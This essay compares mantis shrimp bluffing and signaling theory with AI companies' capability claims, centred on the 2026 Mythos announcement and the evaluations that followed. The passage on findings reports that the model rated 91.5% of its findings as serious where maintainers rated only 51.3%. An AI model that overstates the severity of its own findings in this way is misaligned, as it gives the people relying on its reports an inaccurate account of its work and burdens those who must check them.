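# Bluffing in animal contests as an analogy for AI developers overstating their capabilities

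## How newly molted mantis shrimps bluff

In the study of animal behavior, a bluff is a display of strength by an animal that lacks it. The word doesn't imply conscious intent. Bluffs matter most in contests, in which two animals compete for something only one can hold, such as a burrow. They can work because the surest way for a rival to test a display is to start a fight, which might kill the rival.

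AI companies and governments also claim strengths that outsiders struggle to check. A company may announce a system that can do less than the announcement implies, and its competitors, investors and regulators still have to respond. How useful the comparison with animals is depends on how animal bluffs work. The best-studied example is a small crustacean, the mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini* (now *Neogonodactylus bredini*).

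### Cavities, clubs and threats

*G. bredini* is about two inches long and lives in shallow tropical water, in holes in coral rubble that it can't easily enlarge. It feeds, molts, mates and lays eggs there, and it is exposed to predators whenever it leaves. The University of Exeter's *Secrets of 'smasher shrimp' property ladder revealed* explains that a mantis shrimp needs a burrow big enough to enter and small enough to plug with its armored tail. The animal never stops growing, so it outgrows one hole after another. *Individual recognition and suppression of aggression against former mates in Gonodactylus bredini*, by the Berkeley biologist Roy Caldwell, reports that empty holes are rare in Panama. A homeless animal therefore often has to evict an occupant.

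A contest therefore usually has a resident inside the cavity and an intruder outside it. The resident has the better position, and residents won 69% of the fights in the Exeter study. The outcome also depends on fighting ability, meaning how likely an animal is to win if the dispute becomes a fight (biologists call this resource-holding potential). Fighting ability depends heavily on the animal's size and the condition of its weapons.

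Those weapons are a pair of enlarged limbs that *G. bredini* uses as clubs to crack hard-shelled prey. A single blow can disable or kill another mantis shrimp, and a badly aimed one can injure the animal that delivers it, so both animals benefit from learning about each other before fighting. Caldwell recorded 27 meetings between brooding females and males that were not their former mates. Seventeen involved aggression, but only eight included potentially damaging strikes.

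A threat display is a posture, sound or movement that usually precedes an attack or signals readiness for one. The mantis shrimp's threat display is the meral spread, in which it spreads its striking limbs to the sides and exposes a colored spot on each. The animal making the display is called the signaler, and the one deciding how to respond is the receiver. A receiver that doubts a display can probe it, which means doing anything that tests whether the signaler can carry out the threat.

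Rivals have some reason to take the meral spread seriously, because it can carry true information when the displaying animal has a hard shell. In the related species *N. oerstedii*, animals with darker meral spots have better-performing weapons, and rivals attend to the spots during contests, according to *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations*.

To grow, a crustacean sheds its hard outer skeleton, and the new one starts out soft. For some days after molting, a mantis shrimp can't strike effectively or withstand a strike. A hard-shelled opponent would readily kill it in a fight, according to the biologist Eldridge Adams in a 1995 University of Rochester release. But a molted shrimp inside its hole can see an intruder out in the open much better than the intruder can see it.

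### Testing the bluff

Rick Steger and Caldwell described the bluff in *Science* in 1983. They let a resident settle into a cavity in a 30 cm arena and then introduced a hard-shelled intruder. Some residents were between molts and also had hard shells, while others had just molted. According to Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, hard-shelled residents used the meral spread in only 4 of 19 trials (21%), because they tended to attack immediately. Newly molted residents used it in 15 of 17 (88%). When an intruder called the bluff, the soft resident always fled.

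So a threat in that arena was more often a sign of weakness than of strength. This need not hold in the wild, where soft animals may be a small minority. If one resident in ten were soft at any given time (an invented figure), soft animals would make about 32% of all meral spreads at Steger and Caldwell's rates. An intruder that ignored every threat would then face working clubs the other 68% of the time.

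Thirty-six trials is a small sample, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. The counts don't show whether the display helps a newly molted animal, which may threaten simply because it can't strike.

Adams, then a graduate student under Caldwell, studied that question in Panama. In *Deceptive communication in asymmetric fights of the stomatopod crustacean Gonodactylus bredini* (1990), Adams and Caldwell compared contests against intruders 15% smaller than the resident, equal in size, and 15% larger. Newly molted residents bluffed against smaller intruders, which are the most likely to back off, and tended to flee from larger ones. They also fled if a bluff led to escalation.

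Soft residents that bluffed by threatening were more likely to keep their cavities, and less likely to get hurt, than those that neither threatened nor fled.

Cause is hard to establish here because the animals themselves chose whether to threaten, and a soft animal that threatens could be a day or two further along in hardening than one that doesn't. In *Multimodal signals*, Franklin and colleagues changed the display of *N. oerstedii* residents without changing their fighting ability, by reducing the ultraviolet reflectance of their meral spots. Intruders then performed more offensive acts during the fight, which suggests that the normal display holds intruders back. As the researchers had expected, the change did not affect who won, since the residents could fight as well as before.

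Unlike a hard-shelled resident, a newly molted one can't fight effectively if its threat display fails, so it risks serious harm if an intruder tests the bluff. Fleeing reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the evicted animal is still soft and is now outside among predators.

Adams and Caldwell also found no evidence that intruders became skeptical of later threats after evicting a bluffer, or that residents gave up bluffing after a bluff failed.

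This looks odd in an animal that learns well. Intruders may keep heeding threats because the next resident to spread its limbs may well have a hard shell, and an intruder that had learned to discount them would be struck. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons later built a mathematical model in which such bluffing persists. The bluffer's behavior is easier to understand, because a soft animal that stops threatening still can't fight and can only leave or sit still.

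### What intruders remember

Mantis shrimps learn to recognize particular opponents, largely by smell. Caldwell showed this in 1979 with *N. festae*, another small tropical species. An intruder lost a fight against a resident of its own size and sex. Fifteen minutes later, Caldwell offered the loser an empty cavity containing clean water, water from a stranger's container, or water from the winner's container.

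With clean water, the intruders entered within a minute or two. With a stranger's odor, they were warier and often pushed their armored tails into the entrance first, as if expecting a blow, though no resident was inside. All of them had entered within 13 minutes. With the winner's odor, most sampled the water with their antennules (small front antennae) and fled at once, and only 41% entered during the 15-minute test.

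That result could just mean that losers avoid any smell they have met before. So in 1985 Caldwell had each intruder face one opponent 5% longer than itself, which could hold its cavity, and one 20% shorter, which the intruder could evict. Afterwards the intruders took a median of 19 seconds to enter a cavity that smelled of the animal they had beaten, and 324 seconds to enter one that smelled of the animal that had beaten them. The odors of unfamiliar large and small animals produced no such difference, so the intruders weren't just smelling size.

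The length of this memory matters to a bluffer. Caldwell's study of former mates in *G. bredini* found that it lasts two weeks or more. After about that long apart, former mates behaved aggressively in only 1 of 12 meetings, compared with 17 of 27 for animals that had not paired with each other. According to Mykietiak's summary, the soft period lasts four to ten days. A resident that wins its fights while hard can thus molt and harden again before its neighbors forget losing to it.

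Caldwell argued this in 1986, in work on what he called the deceptive use of reputation. He also found that mantis shrimps perform extra meral spreads in the days before they molt, while they can still fight. Neighbors meet often enough for a reputation to matter, at least in crowded spots. Caldwell has seen up to 22 *G. bredini* living in the cavities of a single rock over several days.

This protection works only if the resident's odor identifies it without also revealing that it is soft. It does not work against strangers, which have no earlier defeat by the resident to remember, so the soft animal has only its display to deter them.

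### Sparring as a cheaper test

An intruder that doesn't know the resident can still learn something about it without an all-out fight. Mantis shrimps have a thick armored tailplate, the telson, and rivals take turns striking each other's. Patrick Green, who studied the behavior with Sheila Patek at Duke University, describes it on a UC Santa Barbara page as a ritual exchange that settles conflicts while keeping injuries low. The shrimps' posture probably helps limit injuries. *Behavior and morphology combine to influence energy dissipation in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)* describes how a competitor coils its telson in front of its body, where it can flex on impact, much as a boxer moves with a punch. Fighters also deliver slower, lower-energy strikes to relatively smaller opponents.

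Green and Patek (2018), in *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, concluded that *G. bredini* assesses its own ability relative to its competitor's. They combined several methods because earlier tests of such models had often been inconclusive. Green describes two possibilities on ScienceBlog. Under mutual assessment, each animal compares itself with the other during the contest, continues if it seems likely to win, and withdraws if it seems outmatched. Under self-assessment, each animal continues until it reaches its own limit and learns nothing about its rival, so sparring tests the opponent only if assessment is mutual.

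Mantis shrimp seem to convey information in a fight through persistence more than force. Green and Patek reported in *Ultrafast weapons in mantis shrimp* that winners strike more often, not harder. But Caldwell, commenting on the sparring work for Live Science, said that in his experience most sparring is between animals that differ in size, injury or molt stage, and that opponents quickly discover and exploit any weakness in a strike.

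A newly molted mantis shrimp can't strike convincingly, and the plate that should absorb its opponent's blows is as soft as the rest of its shell. The first exchange of blows would reveal this weakness, so the bluff has to work before sparring starts. That would explain Steger and Caldwell's observation that soft residents always fled once an intruder called their bluff.

### Bluffs that don't wear off

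A newly molted mantis shrimp is soft, but it becomes dangerous again in about a week. The weakness that slender crayfish and fiddler crabs hide by bluffing lasts much longer.

Some crayfish bluff with claws that are large but have weak muscles. Robbie Wilson and colleagues found that claw size decided the most aggressive disputes. Larger claws were stronger in females, but size was a poor guide to strength in males. Males with large, weak claws routinely won dominance by intimidation, and their weakness was not temporary, as it is in a newly molted mantis shrimp.

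A male fiddler crab that loses his one greatly enlarged claw grows a weaker, more fragile replacement. In the British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, the biologist Simon Lailvaux describes how his team measured a claw's ability to deter rivals separately from its performance in a fight. Males with regenerated claws could still deter rivals, but their claws did worse than original ones once fighting started. In *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012), Candice Bywater reports finding that more male fiddler crabs bluff when they are less likely to get caught.

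Fiddler crabs can counter this kind of bluff. *Fighting fiddler crabs call each other's bluff* (2016) describes work on a mudflat by Daisuke Muramatsu and Tsunenori Koga, who found that males with original claws chose opponents whose large claw was on the same side as their own, and persisted even when the opponent was larger. As a result, 42.9% of them defeated males with regenerated claws that were bigger than their own.

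Adams and Caldwell found no similar skepticism in mantis shrimp intruders, perhaps because wrongly doubting a threat is more dangerous for them. A crab that persists against a sound claw probably loses a shoving match, but a mantis shrimp that persists against a hard-shelled resident risks a blow that can kill it.

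## Why bluffs last when testing them is costly

Bluffs can persist because ignoring a threat is risky when it might be real. Mantis shrimp intruders, for example, keep backing away from meral spreads even though some are bluffs. According to the University of Rochester release, biologists long thought that widespread bluffing within a species would destroy itself. They reasoned, without accounting for this risk, that if false threats worked as well as true ones, weak animals would use them freely, threats would become a poor guide to strength, and rivals would learn to ignore them.

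### When a threat is worth testing

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from the biological literature. Let b be the share of displays that are bluffs, V the value of the cavity to the intruder, and C the cost of meeting an armed resident. Let k be the cost of any probe, whoever turns out to be inside (lost time, say, or exposure to predators). Walking away is worth zero. An intruder that probes takes the cavity from a bluffer and gets hurt by an armed resident, so its average gain is

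bV − (1 − b)C − k

Probing pays when this is above zero, which means when

b > (C + k) / (V + C)

Suppose that 10 of every 100 residents are soft, and that all 10 display, along with 45 of the 90 armed residents. Then b is 10/55, or about 18%. Let V be 10 and k be zero. If the intruder loses 40 by meeting an armed resident, the threshold is 80% and the intruder should defer. If it loses only 2, the threshold is 17% and the intruder should probe, even though the residents behave the same way in both cases.

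Even a small cost of probing can make deferring the better choice again. With C at 2, raising k from zero to 1 is enough, because it lifts the threshold to 25%. If k is as large as V, probing is never worthwhile, even when every display is a bluff.

With C at 40, an intruder should still back off even if 70% of displays were false. This is one way to make sense of the claim in *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) that signals can last even if they are not honest on average. It also makes the intruders in Adams and Caldwell's experiments look less foolish, because an intruder that had exposed one bluffer would have to raise its estimate of b from 18% to 80% to have reason to treat the next threat differently.

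The biological version of this argument comes from Dawkins and Guilford's *The corruption of honest signalling* (1991). Earlier theory had concentrated on the effort and risk that signaling involves for the signaler. Dawkins and Guilford pointed out that receivers also spend effort and take risks, and that reliable information often demands the most of both. A red deer stag's top roaring rate is a good guide to his strength, but he roars at that rate only against a challenger who does the same, and both may end up exhausted. Receivers will often do better with a signal that is easier to assess and right most of the time, which allows some signalers to cheat.

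Receivers should also be more suspicious when they have more to win, because a larger V lowers the threshold in the formula. Dawkins and Guilford interpret some bird studies this way. Many birds have plumage patches that indicate status, and in these studies rivals were more likely to respect the patches when food was scattered than when it was clumped and worth fighting over.

Dawkins and Guilford argued that probing itself usually keeps b from rising past the threshold. As bluffers become common, probing becomes more worthwhile, so more receivers probe and more bluffers get caught. Bluffers also need honest signalers, because only honest signalers make probing dangerous. For mantis shrimps, they proposed that the limit is simply the time an animal spends soft after molting, because bluffing can't increase the number of soft animals, however well it works.

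Some field evidence suggests that receivers' costs shape signals. In *Do aggressive signals evolve towards higher reliability or lower costs of assessment?* (2014), costly calls had the advantage when listeners could compare calls quickly and easily, but low-cost calls did better in natural conditions.

### Free signals that stay honest

The calculation assumes that many displays are true. In 1985 Magnus Enquist asked why any display would be true if it takes no effort and weak animals can make it as easily as strong ones.

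In Enquist's game, two animals compete for something they can't share. Each is weak or strong and knows only its own state. Both show one of two free signals, A or B, at the same time. Each then flees, attacks immediately, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. An honest animal shows A if strong and B if weak. It attacks an opponent that shows the same signal. If the signals differ, it flees if it showed B and waits for the other to leave if it showed A. A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. It wins the prize if its opponent shows B and tries to flee if its opponent shows A.

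*Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) sets out the payoffs. Let C(0) be the cost of fighting an equal and C(1) the cost of facing a stronger opponent, and let half the population be strong.

- An honest weak animal gets nothing from a strong opponent. Against a weak one it has an even chance of winning, which is worth V/2 − C(0).
- A bluffing weak animal gets the whole of V from a weak opponent. A strong opponent attacks it at once, which costs it C(1).

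Honesty does better when V/2 − C(0) is larger than V − C(1), which means C(1) − C(0) is larger than V/2. If the prize is worth 10 and a fight between equals costs 2, bluffing does worse once a beating from a stronger animal costs more than 7. Honest signaling is then an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behavior that no rare alternative can outcompete once most of the population follows it.

Strong animals in this game attack any opponent that shows the same signal they do, because they have an even chance of winning. They catch bluffers this way, though no animal tests an opponent because it suspects a bluff. This result depends on the bluffer being unable to get away, as Számadó (2017) points out in *When honesty and cheating pay off*. If a bluffer could always escape unharmed, C(1) would be close to zero and weak animals would have a strong reason to show A. The risk to a bluffing soft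 mantis shrimp therefore depends largely on whether it can leave its hole before the first blow lands.

### Whether honest and bluffing animals can coexist

Enquist's result describes a population in which everyone is honest. Real populations include some bluffers, and theorists disagree about whether this game can produce a mix of honest animals and bluffers.

Számadó argued in 2000 that bluffing can last because how much a bluffer gains depends on how many others bluff. A bluffer gains most from weak opponents that admit to being weak, and these become scarcer as bluffing spreads. In 2009 Szalai and Számadó simulated evolving populations with eight possible strategies and more than 10,000 combinations of costs and benefits. They found several stable mixtures of honest and bluffing animals.

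Helgesen and colleagues objected in 2013 that Enquist's game allows far more than eight strategies, and that the simulations had changed some payoffs, most visibly those for two animals that both flee. They ran all 324 strategies from random starting populations and found no mixture of honesty and bluffing. They concluded that "there remains no working game theoretical model of such a communication system."

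But Helgesen and colleagues had changed several things at once and had tried only 12 combinations of costs and benefits. Számadó therefore reran the simulations in 2017, varying the assumptions separately. Allowing every strategy made little difference as long as the starting population contained only a few of them. The disputed payoffs made bluffing rarer but didn't eliminate it. The starting population and the range of costs mattered most. Honest signaling and bluffing both nearly disappeared, but only when Számadó adopted all of Helgesen and colleagues' assumptions together.

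This answers the claim that mixtures can't evolve. It is much weaker evidence that they evolve often, since the 3,000 combinations Számadó took from the 2009 study all came from regions where signaling had already appeared. Számadó seems to have the better argument about the starting population, because signals rarely arise from random behavior. They tend to develop from movements that were already informative, such as the opening move of an attack, and a display that spreads the striking limbs could easily have begun that way.

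### Why the weakest and the strongest threaten

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons took a different approach in 1995, with a model based on the mantis shrimp. They explain it in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998).

A resident either threatens or doesn't, and an intruder either attacks or flees. Animals vary in strength, and neither can see how strong the other is, because a shell looks the same from outside whether it is soft or hard. If they fight, the stronger one wins. Fighting harms both, and it harms weaker animals more.

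The threat is unusual in that it does the resident no harm if the intruder leaves. But threatening makes the resident more vulnerable to injury, so a resident that threatens suffers more if a stronger intruder attacks anyway. Signaling therefore harms the signaler only if a receiver tests the signal and it fails.

The model always has a stable outcome in which the weakest and strongest residents threaten and those in between do not. A second invented example shows why. Suppose ten intruders, ranked by strength, visit the same resident one at a time. The weakest four leave whatever the resident does, the next four attack unless it threatens, and the strongest two attack regardless. The cavity is worth 10 on each visit, a fight reduces the payoff by 1 (the same for everyone, for simplicity), and exposure reduces it by 5.

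| Resident | Gain from deterring four intruders | Cost of exposure | Net effect of threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest: loses to every intruder | 4 × (10 + 1) = 44 | 2 × 5 = 10 | +34 |
| Intermediate: loses only to the top two | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 | −6 |
| Strongest: beats every intruder | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 | +4 |

The weakest resident gains most from threatening because it would have lost the cavity to all four of the intruders that its threat drives away. The intermediate resident would have beaten those four anyway, so a threat only saves it from fighting them, while still exposing it to the two strongest intruders. The strongest resident also gains only by avoiding fights, but no intruder can punish it for threatening.

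The table takes the intruders' behavior as given, whereas the full model derives it. Intruders keep respecting threats because some come from the strongest animals in the population, and intruders can't tell which ones. Adams compared the situation to draw poker, in which raising the stakes on a weak hand is sometimes the best play.

It matters that only losers incur the extra penalty. If every threatening resident incurred a penalty of 5 whenever an intruder attacked, even if it won, the strongest resident would face the same payoffs as the intermediate one, so either both would threaten or neither would. If both did, the weakest would too, and the display would carry no information because everyone made it. If neither did, only weak animals would threaten, and the display would mark them as easy targets. Intruders would have no reason to back off in either case.

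Whether real mantis shrimps suffer more when a bluff fails is an open question. The test described in American Scientist is to compare the harm to animals that threaten and lose with the harm to animals that lose without threatening. Adams and Caldwell found that soft residents got hurt less often when they threatened, but this doesn't settle the question because their comparison includes the bluffs that worked.

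Hurd objects instead that information in the 1995 model flows only from resident to intruder, while in most aggressive encounters both animals signal and respond to each other. This limits how far the model extends, though it seems a smaller problem for a resident threatening from inside its hole. Hurd agrees with Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons that strong animals have less to gain from avoiding a fight, so they are more sensitive to a signal's cost. In Hurd's version of Enquist's game, attaching a large enough fixed cost to one display can lead weak animals to use that display and strong animals to use the one without the cost.

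### Waste or trade-offs

That result conflicts with the best-known theory of honest signals, the handicap principle. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals are reliable because they handicap the signaler. A gazelle that leaps high in the air when it sees a predator wastes time and energy, which shows that it has plenty to spare. Many biologists resisted the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that appeared to confirm it. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons themselves described part of their result as a handicap, since strong residents can bear the risk of threatening and intermediate ones can't.

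Számadó and colleagues want biologists to abandon the principle, and argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. In that model, a low-quality male that exaggerates loses more through reduced survival than he gains in matings. A high-quality male signals at the level that suits him best and wastes nothing. The loss from cheating therefore keeps the signal honest, regardless of how much an honest male loses by signaling. They call their alternative "signaling trade-off theory", where a trade-off means that an animal can't increase one thing without reducing another.

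*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) supports this mathematically, working out which costs are compatible with stable honest signaling across a broad class of models. In these models, the cost that honest signalers incur does not affect stability. It can be zero, or even negative, in which case signaling benefits the animal however the receiver responds.

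The 1995 model fits this account better than it fits the idea of waste. The strongest residents in the table lose nothing extra by threatening, and the intermediate ones don't threaten because of what they would lose if the threat failed. The weakest residents are harder to explain. Számadó and colleagues propose that deception arises when the trade-offs that maintain honesty disappear, but a weak resident still loses something if its bluff is exposed. It bluffs because it has even more to gain. For predicting where bluffs will last, then, the resources used in a display matter less than how much a failed bluff adds to what the bluffer would have lost anyway.

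### A test short of a fight

So far the receiver has had to either accept a threat or risk a serious fight. Many contests have a stage in between, like the sparring of mantis shrimps. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) models contests with three stages: display at a distance, low-intensity contact, and a full fight. The contest moves to the next stage only if both animals want it to. Contact reduces each animal's fitness by a small fixed amount, and losing a fight reduces it by a larger one.

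At the display stage, each animal judges the other by its apparent fighting ability, which is its body size multiplied by one plus the size of its signal. An animal of size 1 with a signal of 0.5 looks like an animal of size 1.5. In the honest version of the model, the signal is a weapon, such as an antler, and adds as much to real fighting ability as to apparent ability. In the dishonest version, the signal is something like raised fur, which adds nothing to real ability, and contact reveals the animal's true ability imperfectly.

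Honest and dishonest signals both evolved to exaggerated sizes, but the honest ones grew larger because a weapon is useful during a fight as well as before it.

In the model, dishonest signals first grow and then shrink as fights become more dangerous. When losing a fight does little harm, any contact leads straight to a fight. As losing becomes more harmful, animals become warier of contact, so displays settle more contests and exaggeration becomes more useful. Past a certain point, though, animals that have made contact often stop there because a fight is too dangerous. Contact then lets them learn about a rival without having to fight, so they become more willing to try it, and exaggeration becomes less useful.

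A large C therefore protects a bluff only while the receiver has no safer way to check it. Sparring may not give mantis shrimps a safer way, because an intruder has to come within reach of a threatening resident to begin, and if the resident is hard-shelled, its first blow may be forceful.

Dashtbali and colleagues also explain why receivers don't ignore exaggerated signals. In their model, an animal sees size and signal only in combination, so it can't ignore the exaggeration without losing real information about size. Even weak information can be enough to keep receivers responding. Blanchard's cricket frogs judge rivals by call frequency, although it is only loosely related to fighting ability.

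The model is built on the assumption that a receiver cannot judge a rival's body separately from its raised fur. If it could, it would have no reason to be impressed by the fur.

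## AI companies: claims that outsiders can and cannot test

A capability claim is a public statement by a company or state about what its AI systems can do. It can mix real ability with exaggeration, much as raised fur makes a large animal look larger. Outsiders often see only the combination of ability and exaggeration.

No published work seems to apply the mantis shrimp studies to AI companies, so the comparison below is untested. The nearest precedent, Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), applies signaling theory to companies' good intentions, which they might signal by publishing ethics principles or agreeing to an audit. Rosenstock argues that such a signal carries information only if it goes along with better behavior. Similarly, a capability claim should be informative to outsiders only if companies with weaker systems make it less often.

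| | Newly molted mantis shrimp | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability | How hard its shell is | What its system can do, how reliably, and with how much human help |
| Display | The meral spread | A launch, a demonstration, a test score, or a refusal to release |
| Receiver | One intruder | Investors, customers, regulators and rivals |
| Probe | Starting a fight | Using the system, or an outside evaluation or audit |
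| Cost of exposure | Injury and eviction | Embarrassment, lost business, prosecution |

Animal contests and AI announcements differ mainly in who receives the signal. A mantis shrimp threatens one intruder that wants its cavity, while a company makes the same announcement to investors who hope for a valuable product, customers who need one that works, regulators who want to prevent harm, and rivals who want to know how far behind they are. Rosenstock makes the general point that one public signal may mean different things to different receivers. A claim can therefore succeed with one audience and backfire with another.

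Companies also have more control than animals over whether they are tested. An intruder willing to risk injury can always attack a resident, but outsiders usually can't test an unreleased AI system unless its developer lets them.

### The Mythos announcement

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

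Anthropic gave eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to its Mythos model as launch partners. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a restricted group of its own.

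A company that refuses to release a model because it is supposedly too powerful displays strength. It also displays good intentions, because it gives up sales. The refusal stops most people from checking either by trying the model.

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating it uncritically. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also suspected that it was meant as publicity. Schneier and David Lie made a more specific complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings on 89% of 198 reviewed findings, but not how often the model raised false alarms. A model that flags nearly every real flaw may also flag a lot of sound code,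 and skilled people then have to sort through the results. Without the false-alarm rate, outsiders couldn't tell whether the published successes were typical.

Both pieces give the claim some credence. Schneier accepted that the new models were better at building working attacks without human help, and Schneier and Lie saw the decision to hold Mythos back as evidence of seriousness.

Anthropic did offer one test that outsiders can run later. For many unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. A hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but it stops matching if anyone alters them. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it had already written them down in April. That rules out the possibility that Anthropic invented those findings later, though it can't show that the undisclosed ones are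 real.

### What testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests on Mythos, so it didn't have to rely on examples chosen by Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

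The partners' results support the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times more than it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The partners aren't neutral, since Anthropic was subsidizing their use of the model, but a company has little to gain by pretending that its own software had many vulnerabilities.

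The same update included some of the missing data on false alarms. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and serious.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months after the launch. Only 202 of the 26,153 findings were listed as fixed. Another 247 were listed as withdrawn or duplicates, which led Garrity to doubt Anthropic's accuracy figures. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one of five reported vulnerabilities turned out to be real.

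The small number of fixes is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had sent fewer than 10% of its findings to the people who maintain the software, because human reviewers had to check them first. Withdrawing a bad report is also presumably quicker than repairing a real flaw, so early outcomes will tend to look worse than later ones. Claude's severity ratings are harder to excuse. Among findings for which the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own reviewers had found a similar gap.

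### Whether Mythos was unique

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested a different part of the claim. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, which all eight spotted. Fort then gave six models the repaired code three times each, and only one recognized all three times that the flaw was gone.

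The test made the search much easier than it had been for Mythos. A critic in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that the models had received short snippets, with hints, whereas the hard part is often knowing where in a huge program to look. Fort agrees that the experiment doesn't show small models doing the whole job. AISLE's record is better evidence that finding serious flaws at scale didn't require Mythos. Since mid-2025, AISLE had used a mix of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects.

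But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete working attacks, and this, more than its ability to find flaws, was why the company restricted it. Schneier and Lie cite Mythos's 181 usable attacks from a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two from Anthropic's previous flagship. Fort also thinks Mythos stood apart in building attacks, although AISLE had not given the smaller models the tools to try this properly.

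Any lead Mythos had was brief. AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it scored 71.4% on expert tasks to Mythos's 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though a newer version of Mythos had by then reached 6 of 10. Later in the year, a researcher used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, to find new vulnerabilities, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*.

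Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. Its safeguards divert risky requests to a weaker model, while vetted partners got a less restricted version called Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The April announcement had named a wider release with better safeguards as the eventual goal, so this wasn't quite a reversal.

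Mythos wasn't a bluff, since it could find and exploit serious flaws, and did so better than the models AISI had tested before it. But the count of serious flaws was inflated, and any impression that only Mythos could find them was wrong. In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Given Mozilla's results, that seems too strong if it includes Anthropic's older models, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Nobody can test the remaining claim, that an unrestricted release in April would have done great harm, because Anthropic didn't release Mythos that way.

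The claim of danger also reached the US government, which placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report that prompted the order. Fort had made much the same argument about Mythos in April. A company that benefits from looking uniquely powerful to customers and investors may need to convince a worried government that its models are ordinary.

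### A mathematical claim that lasted days

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website that lists these problems, replied that the site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but wasn't new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

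Weil may well have believed the claim. Rosenstock warns against assuming that misleading signals are deliberate, because then anyone who questions a signal is accusing the sender of bad intentions. The ease of testing the claim mattered more here than his intent. The papers were public, the claim was specific, and the people best able to check it were already paying attention.

AI has since solved much harder problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

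A Lean proof is a computer file that spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. A skeptic doesn't have to trust the company or even understand the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the advertised theorem and that the theorem isn't among the file's assumptions, but this is far less work than checking a long proof by hand. Checking takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if false claims are rare.

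Few other claims are this easy to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Software can easily check answers in those fields, which also makes them well suited to training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A verified proof is much weaker evidence of an AI system's reliability at, say, managing a project than of its ability in mathematics.

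### Hidden human labor

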